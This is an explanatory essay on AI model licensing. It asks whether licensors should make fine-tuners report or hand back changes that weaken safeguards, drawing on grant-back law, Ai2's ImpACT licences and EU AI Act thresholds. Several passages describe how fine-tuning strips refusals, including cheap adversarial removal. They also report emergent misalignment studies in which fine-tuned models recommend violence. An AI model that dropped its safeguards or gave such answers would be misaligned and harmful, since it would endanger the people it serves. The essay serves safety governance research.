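# Should AI model licensors require fine-tuners to report or return safety-relevant changes?

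## Model licences, fine-tuning and grant-back clauses

A model licence sets the terms on which the developer of an AI model, the licensor, lets others use and modify the model. A fine-tuner is a person or firm that trains the model further, or otherwise alters it, for its own purpose. Fine-tuners usually want the model to do a particular job better, but their changes can also weaken the protections that keep it from helping with serious harm, sometimes without anyone noticing. A licence could require the fine-tuner to tell the licensor when that happens, or to hand over the altered model. Patent licences have long contained a related term, the grant-back, which gives the patent owner rights in the licensee's improvements. Grant-backs have been assessed under competition law for about eighty years.

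### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

Today's general-purpose AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of small processing units, each passing numbers on to the next layer. The model's weights are the strengths of the connections between units. During training, an algorithm measures the errors in the model's outputs and adjusts the weights a little, repeating this for billions or trillions of examples. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Training produces a set of files. Anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model, but even the developer can learn little about how it will behave from reading the weights.

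Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a much smaller and narrower body of data. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a general-purpose model trained further on a large collection of radiological images. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights and produces a new model, called the derivative model, which keeps most of the original's capabilities. This costs far less than training the original. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples taken from the output of a stronger model.

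A safeguard is a trained behaviour or an added filter meant to stop a model from helping with serious harm. Trained safeguards are stored in the weights. Before release, the developer trains the model to refuse requests such as those for help making a weapon. A filter is separate software that checks the model's inputs and outputs and blocks what it recognises as dangerous. Fine-tuning mainly threatens the trained behaviour. The weights that produce refusals also produce everything else the model does, so fine-tuning it to read X-rays better can disrupt its refusals, and the X-ray data contains nothing that would restore them. A filter works only while someone runs it, and a fine-tuner with the weights on its own computers doesn't have to.

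A small amount of fine-tuning can compromise a model's safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 demonstration in which ten adversarially designed examples, costing less than 20 US cents, compromised the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2. Both models are long out of date, so the figure is no guide to what the same attack would cost against a current model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, cites research in which harmless, commonly used datasets also eroded safeguards, so the damage can occur without an attacker. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of publicly downloadable text models specifically to disable safeguards, and that enough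 fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model.

Someone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards is unlikely to comply with a duty to report it to the licensor. A firm that accidentally weakened them while fine-tuning the model for radiology might well comply, but it will not know there is anything to report unless it tests the new model on something other than radiology.

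### How a model licence differs from other licences

A licence is permission to do what the owner could otherwise forbid. The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Antitrust Guidelines for the Licensing of Intellectual Property* (August 2016 draft) describe a patent as a right to exclude others from making, using or selling an invention for a set period. This right holds even against someone who arrived at the same invention independently. A patent licence is therefore essentially a promise not to sue. The patent document has to disclose the invention, so a competent licensee can sometimes build it without further help from the owner.

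A fine-tuner needs permission to use a model and either its weights or access to a computer that holds them. The licensor can refuse to provide the weights or access, which gives it a practical control that a patent owner lacks. Once it has provided them, its legal position is less clear than a patent owner's. Copyright protects original expression but lets others create something similar independently. Trade secret law protects information only while its owner tries to keep it secret, so it doesn't help a company that has posted its weights publicly. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) points out that it is uncertain how copyright applies to AI systems at all. The remaining option is contract, which binds only those who agreed to it.

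Software licences are a closer comparison. The most common open-source licences, such as MIT and Apache, do not limit what people use the code for. Some others contain "copyleft" terms, which require anyone who reuses part of the code in new software to apply the original licence's requirements to that software too. Many model licences instead restrict uses. The licence for BLOOM, a multilingual language model, lets people build on the model but bars them from using it to spread verifiably false information or to predict whether an individual will commit a crime.

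McDuff and colleagues counted such licences on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In January 2024 the site held 174,163 model repositories with a licence attached, and 24.0% of them used one of the "responsible AI licences" with restrictions on use, up from 1% in September 2022. Weighted by downloads, these licences ranked fourth, so the most popular models mostly used something else. McDuff and colleagues also sorted 77 clauses from seven licences and found that nearly all of them prohibit something. They had selected only clauses about use, so they would have missed a reporting duty elsewhere in the same documents. Still, the drafters plainly relied on prohibitions, whereas a duty to report would let the fine-tuner make a change as long as they disclosed it.

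Changes to a model are also harder to interpret than changes to software. Programmers can compare two versions of a program's source code and see which lines changed. Comparing two sets of weights shows that many numbers changed but very little about which requests the new model will now comply with, so somebody has to run tests to find out.

### Three routes of access

How much the licensor can find out by itself depends on how the fine-tuner gets at the model.

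In hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads training examples and the licensor or a cloud provider trains the model on its own servers. The customer then uses the finished model over the internet and never holds the weights. A licensor that hosts the model can access the training data, the derivative model and the traffic, though it may accept limits on that access to protect privacy. It can test the new model before the customer uses it, run its own filters around it, and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Such a licensor would learn little from the customer's test results that it could not measure itself. It would learn more from reports of what the customer plans to do, because, as Tse and colleagues observe, even a provider that monitors usage has a narrow view of what people build downstream. If a cloud provider hosts the model, the licensor sees only what the provider passes on.

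OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform, a prominent service of this kind, and no longer admits new users, according to a notice in its developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*. A customer's post on the company's forum, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, quotes an email saying that active customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027. Models already fine-tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. The company's reasons may be unrelated to safety, but the closure reduces the kind of fine-tuning that a licensor can observe most fully.

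A negotiated licence to hold the weights is the arrangement most like a patent licence. The licensor picks a partner, signs a contract and delivers a copy, which the partner runs and modifies on its own machines. Such arrangements get little attention. Bengio and colleagues mention in passing that companies can give some users limited access to weights, but they leave this out of their scale of access levels, which runs from fully closed to fully open. The licensor knows who the fine-tuner is but can see what the fine-tuner does only through the reports or inspections the contract provides for. A reporting duty would add the most here, because a known party can owe it and the licensor has no other source for the information.

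The remaining route is the public download, or open-weight release. Anyone can download the files, run them, alter them and pass them on, and the developer cannot recall them. Hugging Face and similar sites can take a model down, which stops casual users, but copies persist elsewhere. Tse and colleagues note that the developer can no longer monitor deployments, spot patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. An open-weight release can still come with a licence, and Meta's Llama models carry fairly restrictive ones, but the licensor has no reliable way of knowing who has accepted the terms.

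### The grant-back

Suppose a firm owns the patent on a bottling machine and licenses a drinks company to build and use it. The drinks company then invents and patents a valve that doubles the machine's speed. Each can now block the other. The drinks company still needs the original licence to run the faster machine, because that machine contains the firm's patented one, and the firm needs the drinks company's permission to fit the valve to its own machines.

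A grant-back clause settles this in advance. When the drinks company signs the licence, it agrees that the patent owner will have rights in any improvement. If the grant-back is non-exclusive, both may use the valve, and the drinks company may also license it to others. An exclusive grant-back, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2026) define it, prevents the licensee from exploiting its own improvement, whether in production or by licensing it out.

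Patent owners ask for grant-back clauses chiefly because they fear being shut out of later versions of their own technology. An owner with that fear may prefer not to license at all, and then the licensee's improvement is never made. Price is also a reason, since nobody can know at the outset what the improvements will be worth, and a share in them can replace a higher royalty. A non-exclusive grant-back can also spread an improvement, because the owner may pass it on to other licensees. But an engineer whose employer must give up an improvement has less reason to design one. The European Commission considers exclusive grant-backs likely to reduce the licensee's incentive to innovate, and American courts have been weighing that loss against the benefits since the 1940s.

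Competition law applies because a licence is an agreement between businesses. In the United States, the Sherman Act outlaws monopolisation and "every contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade" (quoted in the FTC's guide to the antitrust laws). In the European Union, Article 101 prohibits agreements that prevent, restrict or distort competition. US and EU authorities regard licensing as generally good for competition, but look for particular terms that harm it.

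### Improvements and deteriorations

A safety term in a model licence could take several forms. A reporting duty would require the fine-tuner to tell the licensor about a change without handing it over. A modest version would require the fine-tuner to send in test results when its model does worse than the original on a named safeguard test. A return duty would require it to deliver the modification itself, which might mean altered weights, training data or code. A full grant-back would also give the licensor the legal right to use what the fine-tuner made.

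The law of grant-backs is only a partial guide to which of these a licensor may demand, because patent grant-backs cover improvements and a safety duty would mostly cover deteriorations. A licensee who invents a better valve would rather keep it, since it is worth money, and the objection to grant-backs is that licensees who expect to lose their inventions will stop inventing. That objection doesn't apply to a defect such as a radiology model's new willingness to discuss nerve agents, which has no commercial value to the firm selling the model and which nobody wants fine-tuners to keep producing. Fine-tuners also have a stronger motive for secrecy. An inventor has to publish the valve to patent it, whereas a firm whose model has a weakened safeguard has every reason to keep quiet about it or not to look for it.

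Some safety-relevant changes are also commercially valuable. Some customers want a model that refuses less, and a firm that serves them is selling the weakened safeguard. Other changes are improvements, such as a better way of making a model resist manipulation. Harmful and useful changes are also combined in the same weights, so a firm that must return its weights because the model refuses too little also hands over its other improvements, such as better performance in radiology. The concern that grant-back clauses weaken licensees' incentive to innovate therefore applies with nearly full force to a duty to return weights, but much less to a duty to report test scores.

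Even a requirement only to report changes can raise a competition problem. Many licensors sell their own products, so a fine-tuner may be both a customer and a rival. What it plans to release, and when, is commercially sensitive. The European Commission warns that exchanging such information under a licence can help competitors coordinate, and it accepts these exchanges most readily where the licence could not work without them. How serious the problem is depends partly on the licensor's market power, meaning its ability to keep prices up, or quality and innovation down, without losing business to rivals.

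A clause that passes that test may still be unenforceable. The licensor would have to show that the fine-tuner agreed to the duty, that the clause defined the duty clearly enough for a court to find a breach, and that failing to report a test score caused a loss the court can remedy. Such a loss could be hard to prove because most of the people a weakened model might injure are not parties to the contract.

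Open-weight models raise the most basic doubt about a duty to report or return changes, which is whether anyone can be held to it. A developer that has published its weights cannot identify all its fine-tuners, and those it would most like to hear from are the least likely to come forward. This gap matters because *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary systems.

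## Reporting a change, returning it and licensing it back

A licence can require a fine-tuner that changes a model to tell the public that the model is no longer the original, report the change privately to the licensor, give the licensor a copy of the altered weights or training data, or grant the licensor legal rights in what it has made. It can impose any one of these duties without the others.

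### Four duties

A public notice accompanies the model, usually in a text file or on the download page. Often it states only that the model was modified. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which covered the company's open models before the current generation, require modified files to carry "prominent notices stating that you modified the files". Such a notice takes a few minutes to write and reveals no secrets. It protects the licensor's reputation by showing people that someone else helped shape the model's behaviour. But the licensor learns of the change only if it comes across the model, and a notice can be truthful without mentioning safeguards.

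How much work a private report to the licensor takes depends on its contents. A fine-tuner can describe a model's intended use in a few minutes, but to report test results it has to run the test, including on the original model unless the licensor supplies that score. Reporting also reveals something about the fine-tuner's business to a possible competitor. The licensor can use the report to ask questions, look for the same fault in other derivative models, warn other fine-tuners and correct its own instructions. But unless the contract also lets it inspect the model, it has to trust the reported results.

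Delivering the altered weights or training data takes little effort, but the weights also contain the fine-tuner's other improvements, and the data may be confidential or belong to someone else. Once the licensor has the files, it can run its own tests, including ones the fine-tuner never thought of, and study how the training damaged the safeguard. Having the files doesn't automatically give it permission to do anything else with them. A contract could limit it to safety testing and require it to delete the files afterwards.

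A fine-tuner can give the licensor rights to a derivative model without handing over any files. If it grants a non-exclusive licence, it can carry on as before, but the licensor can compete with it by selling the same model. If it assigns the model, which means transferring ownership, it needs the licensor's permission to keep using it. The licensor can then sell the model or forbid others to distribute it. But a licensor that has never received the weights can't test them, so having the rights does little to help it learn whether a safeguard has been weakened. The power to stop distribution could be useful, but a licensor can get it more simply by making distribution conditional on passing a test.

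### The ImpACT licences

The ImpACT licences are the closest precedent for a reporting duty. The Allen Institute for AI, now known as Ai2, introduced this family of three licences for models and datasets in August 2023. Ai2 (2023) explained in its newsletter that regulation takes time to establish and that it wanted something researchers could use in the meantime.

A group of lawyers, ethicists and scientists rated each release as low, medium or high risk, and the rating determined the licence. Users could modify the material for their own purposes at every level. According to Ai2's plain-language summary, they could share low-risk material and anything they made from it. They could share what they made from medium-risk material but not the material itself, and they could share neither for high-risk material. All three licences also prohibited a list of uses, including military surveillance.

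Ai2's *ImpACT License Low Risk* (2024) required a fine-tuner to tell Ai2 what a derivative was for before releasing it, either by completing a form called a Derivative Impact Report or by sending similar information in writing. Derivatives included separate models trained on the original's output to perform similarly. A fine-tuner that kept its model in-house did not have to report it. Ai2 could publish the information it received, but the fine-tuner owned the derivative and did not have to deliver it or license it back. Anyone distributing a modified model also had to attach a prominent notice stating what they had changed.

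Ai2's *Derivative Impact Report Form* began with an email address and a full legal name, with no aliases allowed. Someone who had made both a model and a dataset had to file twice. According to GeekWire, other items covered intended uses, funding sources, energy consumption and the origin of the data. Ai2 expected the form to take a few minutes and compared the result to a quick version of a model card, the short document in which developers describe a model. The form's main weakness as a precedent for safety reporting is that a fine-tuner could complete it honestly without ever testing whether its model still refused dangerous requests, so Ai2 could learn about a medical chatbot without learning that it had become easier to misuse.

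The drafters evidently considered why people might be reluctant to report. A licensee who brought or joined a lawsuit against someone based on information in that person's report lost the licence immediately. GeekWire called this a liability exemption, which seems too strong, because the clause could deter only other licensees. It gave no protection against a regulator, or against an injured customer who had never accepted the licence, and even a licensee with a valuable claim might choose to sue and give up a free dataset.

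The penalties for failing to report were fairly mild. Ai2 could give notice and end the licence if the fine-tuner did not correct the failure within 30 days. The fine-tuner then had to delete its copies of the original and provide any further information about its derivatives that Ai2 requested. Someone who had declined to fill in a short form seems unlikely to provide a longer account. Ai2 reserved its tougher remedies for breaches of the use restrictions. For those, it could post a public notice of the violation, and the licensee agreed in advance that Ai2 could seek a court order.

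Ai2's *ImpACT License High Risk* (2024) has the words "Intentionally Omitted" where the reporting duty would be. Users could not distribute anything they made, even as a hosted service, so there would be no release to report. Yet under the same licence Ai2 retains "all right, title, and interest" in any derivative the user creates. This resembles an exclusive grant-back, because users could exploit their own work only internally and only with Ai2's permission. A court might question whether "retains" can transfer rights in something the user has yet to make. On paper, Ai2 would own models that nobody had to describe or deliver to it. Leaving out reports makes sense if harm comes only from distribution, but employees can misuse an internal model too, and a licensor would presumably most want to hear about changes to its riskiest material.

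Ai2 attached these terms to real releases. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Bhagia et al., 2023) describes a medium-risk dataset of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for training language models. Anyone who created a derivative of it had to submit an impact report and make the report public. On Hugging Face, people had to accept the licence and share their contact details before they could download a medium-risk model, and Ai2 put a low-risk dataset behind a similar form. Ai2 therefore had at least a claimed identity for each person who downloaded the files directly from there. The AI news site The Decoder reported that some critics complained about the number of clauses and argued that Dolma could not count as open source.

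The institute had planned to use the licences first for OLMo, its open language model. But when Ai2 released OLMo in early 2024, it put the weights, code and intermediate versions under Apache 2.0, which does not require users to report to the licensor. The model's developers reasoned that comparable models were already available on very permissive terms, so a stricter licence for theirs would not remove the overall risk. This is a serious difficulty for any single licensor, because a fine-tuner who dislikes a reporting duty can start from somebody else's model.

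Dolma followed in April 2024, when Ai2 moved it to ODC-BY, a standard open-data licence that requires attribution. Ai2 said in *Making a switch* (2024) that researchers had used the dataset in unexpected ways, such as predicting what data the makers of closed models had trained on, and that their feedback had persuaded it that such work needed a more flexible licence. People who had already downloaded Dolma could use it under the new terms, so they were freed from the reporting duty too. Ai2 didn't single out the reports as a problem, and the ban on redistributing the dataset may have bothered researchers more than a form that took a few minutes.

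Ai2 had said it planned to show the reports on its website. It does not appear to have published any, or to have disclosed how many it received, so there is no public evidence of whether fine-tuners complied. The precedent shows how such a duty can be drafted and how quickly a willing licensor dropped the duty for its best-known releases (after about eight months, in Dolma's case), but not whether the reports would be useful. *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues, 2026) returns to part of the idea. It finds that developers of derivative models rarely disclose energy and water use, and proposes a shared system for reporting it.

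### What current public licences ask for

The public licences of the larger open-weight developers mostly direct information to the next user. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) does not require fine-tuners to report modifications to Meta. A fine-tuner that distributes its model must display the words "Built with Llama", begin the model's name with "Llama" and pass on a copy of the agreement. As between Meta and the fine-tuner, the fine-tuner owns its modifications.

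Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* comes closest to requiring reports. It lists web pages and an email address for reporting violations, bugs and "other problems that could lead to a violation", which would probably include a weakened safeguard. But the sentence begins with "Please report", so a fine-tuner that doesn't report one has not clearly breached the policy. Meta's use policy for the older Llama 3 is firmer about informing customers, forbidding users to "fail to appropriately disclose to end users any known dangers" of their systems. A firm that discovered a loss of refusals in its Llama 3 derivative might therefore have to tell its customers but not Meta.

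Google now places fewer conditions on fine-tuners. Its earlier terms required them to mark modified files and to include Google's use restrictions as an enforceable part of their own agreements. With *Gemma 4* (2026), Google switched to the Apache licence, citing its "well-understood terms for modification, reuse, and further development". Apache still requires fine-tuners to mark modified files but does not include the use restrictions.

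The French developer Mistral AI's research licence also requires prominent notices on modified models. The company released *Mistral Medium 3.5* (2026) under a modified version of the MIT licence, though it now directs new users to a successor, Mistral Large 4. An earlier licence of this type, Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), requires an attribution notice and grants no rights to companies with monthly revenue above $20 million. AI21's *Jamba Open Model License Agreement* requires anyone who distributes a derivative to impose the agreement on recipients and keep an attribution notice. NVIDIA has used a licence term that directly addresses the disabling of guardrails. It makes keeping or replacing the guardrails a condition of the licence but doesn't require a report.

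These licences leave some of the largest users to negotiate their own terms. A company above Mistral AI's revenue limit needs separate permission, and under the Llama 4 agreement a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must request a licence from Meta. If reporting duties already exist, they are most likely to be in these negotiated contracts, which are usually confidential.

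### Reporting terms in negotiated licences

Lawyers have begun to recommend such duties, mainly to help licensors comply with the European Union's AI Act. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, and providers' obligations continue after release. A fine-tuner becomes the provider of a new model, with its own obligations, only if it changes the original significantly. The European Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, which is far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

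The law firm Orrick infers in its note on these rules, *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), that the original provider is probably responsible for the smaller changes, unless the fine-tuner markets the model under its own name. But the Act doesn't require the fine-tuner to tell the provider anything, so the provider could be responsible for a change it doesn't know about.

Orrick advises providers to use the contract to require timely reports of any fine-tuning, with enough documentation to satisfy the Act, and to reserve a right to audit. The fine-tuner would also reimburse the provider for the cost of updating its disclosures and for any fine caused by the fine-tuner's breach. An audit right goes further than a report but stops short of delivery, because the licensor can check what the fine-tuner has told it without necessarily taking a copy of the model.

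A duty like this would cover far more modifications than a safety report needs to, since any fine-tuning might affect the provider's documentation. It could also miss the important fact, which is whether the model still refuses harmful requests. A fine-tuner could supply all the training and data details the provider needs for its forms without testing for this.

It is unknown how many signed contracts follow this advice. Customers' lawyers tend to want vendors to report to customers instead. An article in the National Law Review, for instance, recommends that customers obtain audit rights over their AI vendors and that vendors disclose model updates and safety incidents. A fine-tuner is also a customer, and might reasonably agree to report a weakened safeguard if the licensor promised to share what it learned from other fine-tuners' reports.

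The AI Act exempts providers of openly licensed models from some obligations, but only if people may freely use, modify and redistribute the model. Orrick warns that extra contract terms could also endanger this exemption. The Commission accepts "specific, safety-oriented terms" that reasonably restrict dangerous uses. A reporting duty doesn't restrict any use, so it is unclear whether the Commission would accept it on the same basis.

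### A specimen clause and a medical example

A duty aimed at safeguards could cover far fewer changes than Orrick's version while telling the licensor more than a Derivative Impact Report did. The specimen clause below is an illustration and comes from no actual licence:

> If a derivative model does worse than the original model on [a named safeguard test] by more than [a set margin], the fine-tuner must send the licensor the test results and its release plans within 30 days. The fine-tuner need not deliver weights or training data, and the licensor gains no rights in the derivative model.

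Suppose a firm holds a model's weights under a negotiated licence and trains the model on medical dialogues so that it can answer patients' questions. The licence specifies a test of 500 dangerous requests and a margin of five percentage points. (All the figures here are invented.) The original model refuses 480 of the requests (96%), while the firm's model refuses 430 (86%). The firm did not intend this drop. The doctors in the dialogues answer nearly every question, including blunt ones about overdoses, and training on them has probably made the model more likely to answer requests in general.

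The score fell by ten points, twice the margin, so the firm has to report the change. It sends the licensor both scores and says it plans to offer the model to clinics in the spring. It keeps the weights and the dialogues, which contain things patients said in confidence. Most of the expense is in running the test, which the firm had to do anyway to discover the problem.

The licensor can ask which kinds of request the model has started to answer. It can also warn other firms that are training on medical dialogues, and suggest mixing examples of refusals into the data. It can't check the scores or forbid the release. Under the specimen clause, the firm could launch the day after the test and report four weeks later, whereas the low-risk ImpACT licence required the report before release. But the specimen clause covers a model that the firm uses only internally, which the ImpACT duty did not.

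If a public notice recorded only that the firm had trained the model on medical dialogues, the firm's customers, the clinics, would learn nothing about the refusals. Publishing the scores would let clinics take precautions, but it would also help people looking for a compliant model find one.

Delivering the derivative model would allow the licensor to investigate properly. It would also give the licensor, a potential competitor, the firm's medical improvements and perhaps some patients' details, since models can memorise parts of their training data. If the licensor also received a licence to the model, it could sell the model to clinics itself, but that would not help fix the problem with refusals.

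The clause has gaps that a real contract would need to close. It doesn't expressly require the firm to run the test, so a firm that never runs it will have no results to send. It also doesn't specify when the 30 days begin or whether the licensor may show the report to anyone else. If the firm retrains the model within a week and restores its refusals, the clause read literally still requires a report on the faulty version, although an account of the repair would be the most useful thing to send by then. A fine-tuning project can also produce dozens of intermediate versions, many of which the firm will discard within hours. Unless the contract limits the duty to versions that somebody uses or releases, the firm could owe a report on each one that falls below the margin.

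## Which changes to a model are safety-relevant

A duty to report needs a trigger, a condition under which the fine-tuner must report. In the specimen clause, the trigger is a drop in the model's score on a safeguard test. A licensor could instead require a report on every derivative model, or only when the fine-tuner uses a large amount of computing power, removes a named safeguard or trains the model for a sensitive purpose. The fine-tuner can check these conditions without running a safety test, but they are weak evidence of whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

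### Every derivative model

Requiring a report on every derivative model leaves the least room for dispute. The fine-tuner doesn't have to judge whether its change matters, and the licensor hears about changes that neither side thought to test for. But people fine-tune models constantly, and most reports would concern routine changes, such as better product descriptions. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained more than 100 derivative models for a single paper, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. The licensor would have to identify the dangerous models with little information unless the reports included test results.

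The rule also has gaps. A firm that runs the model without its filter but leaves the weights unchanged hasn't made a derivative model. It isn't always clear what counts as one, either. The European Commission (2025) acknowledges that distillation (training one model on another's output), compression and merging make it difficult to say where one model ends and another begins.

### The EU's computing-power threshold

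The EU threshold mentioned in the previous section, a third of the computing power used to train the original model, comes from the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025. It is a measurable stand-in for the vaguer question of whether the modification significantly changes the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". Systemic risk is the AI Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models.

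Developers measure this in floating point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. For an invented model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴. Now suppose a firm fine-tunes the model on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, 3 million tokens in all:

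6 × 70 billion × 3 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The firm would need about 1.7 million times as much computing power to reach the threshold. The number of weights is the same in both calculations and cancels out, so the test depends only on the amount of data. The firm would become a provider only after training on more than 5 trillion tokens.

A fine-tuner that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model is in the systemic-risk class and a third of 10²³ if it isn't. Oddly, if the example model is outside the systemic-risk class, a fine-tuner that knows the model's training compute has a threshold about 63 times higher than one that doesn't. Even the lower threshold corresponds to about 79 billion tokens, far more than a typical fine-tuning dataset contains.

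The threshold therefore misses small but harmful changes. In an experiment described below, training on 6,000 examples, the same number as above, made one model recommend violence. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which training on only 100 harmless examples severely degraded a model's safety. In *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection from their experience as compliance professionals, and add that modifiers may struggle to estimate the computing power at all. Orrick notes that the guidelines don't specify whether a series of small modifications counts together toward the threshold. The threshold would also catch some changes needlessly, such as very extensive training on a company's archives that left every safeguard intact.

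The Commission chose the threshold to decide who must document a model, not to detect weakened safeguards. It says that few modifications may currently meet the threshold, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". A fine-tuner whose modification meets it has to document only that modification, but if the original model is in the systemic-risk class, the fine-tuner takes on further duties, including notifying the Commission.

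The one-third figure remains in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, which says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". The FAQ presents the figure as the test, while the guidelines call it indicative, so a small modification that plainly raises systemic risk could still make the modifier a provider. The guidelines are not legally binding but describe how the Commission intends to enforce the Act. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and include fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The numbers may change, since LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets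 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of compute thresholds among the year's priorities.

### How fine-tuning alters safeguards

A drop on a safeguard test is much closer to what the licensor wants to know. The test detects unintended losses as well as deliberate removal of safeguards. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which a Llama 2 model lost some of its safety training after learning to solve grade-school maths problems.

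In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tested how often fine-tuning on harmless data makes a model less safe. They fine-tuned four small open-weight models on five harmless datasets, gave the resulting models 1,840 unsafe requests, and used another model, Llama Guard 3, to judge whether the answers were harmful. Four of the datasets had answers that could be marked right or wrong, which gives 16 combinations of model and dataset. For the most accurate version from each combination, the share of harmful answers rose in 11 of the 16, in eight of them by less than three percentage points. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, went from 9.4% to 17.1% after training on yes/no reading questions. The share fell in the other five combinations. Qwen3-4B went from a high 27.0% to 8.5% after training on school maths.

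The two largest increases came from Qwen models trained on multiple-choice science questions. One model rose from 6.8% to 35.8%. These figures are misleading because the models had learned to reply with a single letter, often even to dangerous requests, and Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. With a five-point margin, three of the 16 models would have needed a report, and two of those reports would probably have been false alarms.

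A firm is unlikely to notice a real loss of safety during its ordinary quality checks. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for models adapted after release, found that harmless fine-tuning could bring back harmful behaviour while output quality held steady or improved.

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated ones, an effect that Betley, Warncke and colleagues call emergent misalignment. They first reported it in 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and none mentioned it. As expected, the new model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, but it also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it suggested that someone unhappy with their husband hire a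 hitman. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Models trained on secure code did not behave this way.

The insecure-code models typically continued to refuse explicit harmful requests, which is a problem for the specimen clause. A firm could test its model on such requests, pass, and have no obligation to the licensor under the clause, even though the model was recommending murder to people who asked for help with their marriage. The misbehaviour can also depend on how a question is asked. Betley and colleagues got more misaligned answers when they asked for replies formatted like the training data, even from some models that had seemed unaffected.

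Later studies have found the effect in other models, though to very different degrees. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the damage as broad but uneven across test questions.

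Domingues and colleagues made the widest comparison, with eight open-weight models, 13 datasets and 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour. They scored each change as the increase in misbehaviour divided by the largest increase possible, so a rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5. The models' average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Qwen's low score may partly reflect its unusual design, since the fine-tuning method was applied to less of that model than of the others. They trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so the exact numbers could change with another run.

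When they trained the models on the same prompts but with good answers, almost no emergent misalignment appeared. A firm with sound training data therefore has more reason to worry about weakened refusals than about emergent misalignment, although it may not know that its data is sound, since a large collection of code can easily contain security flaws. They also found that help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons changed less on average than any other behaviour, whereas deception changed the most in several models, so a safeguard test limited to weapons would miss much of what fine-tuning does.

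### The test, the margin and the bill

The contract has to name the test, because different tests can give opposite results. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained an eight-billion-weight Llama model on school maths, it became safer than the original on one set of unsafe requests and less safe on another. A short test can also miss harmful changes. Domingues and colleagues found that the eight questions most studies use gave a score of zero after training on insecure code, while their own longer test showed an increase in discriminatory answers. The short test did track the overall amount of misbehaviour fairly well, so it might work as a first check.

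The same safety test can give different results depending on how it is run. Fraser and colleagues found that changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, substantially affected their safety measurements. A usable clause would therefore name the test and also specify the temperature, the judge that scores the answers, the number of runs, and how to treat answers that make no sense.

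Chance also affects whether a firm has to report. In the medical example in the previous section, the original model refused 480 of 500 dangerous requests and the margin was five points, so a firm must report if its model refuses fewer than 455. Suppose its model would refuse 90% of such requests in the long run, six points below the original's 96%. If each answer is an independent draw, the model will still pass by refusing 455 or more about one time in four. A firm that ran the test three times would have a better than even chance of passing at least once. A test with only 50 requests would also produce false alarms, because a model that had not changed at all would breach the margin about one time in 20.

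A five-point fall in refusals, from 96% to 91%, more than doubles the share of dangerous requests that the model answers, from 4% to 9%. A margin tighter than five points would catch more of these losses but would need a longer test to keep false alarms down. The comparison should always be with the licensor's own model. Otherwise, each fine-tuner in a chain could lose four points from the previous version, and none would have to report.

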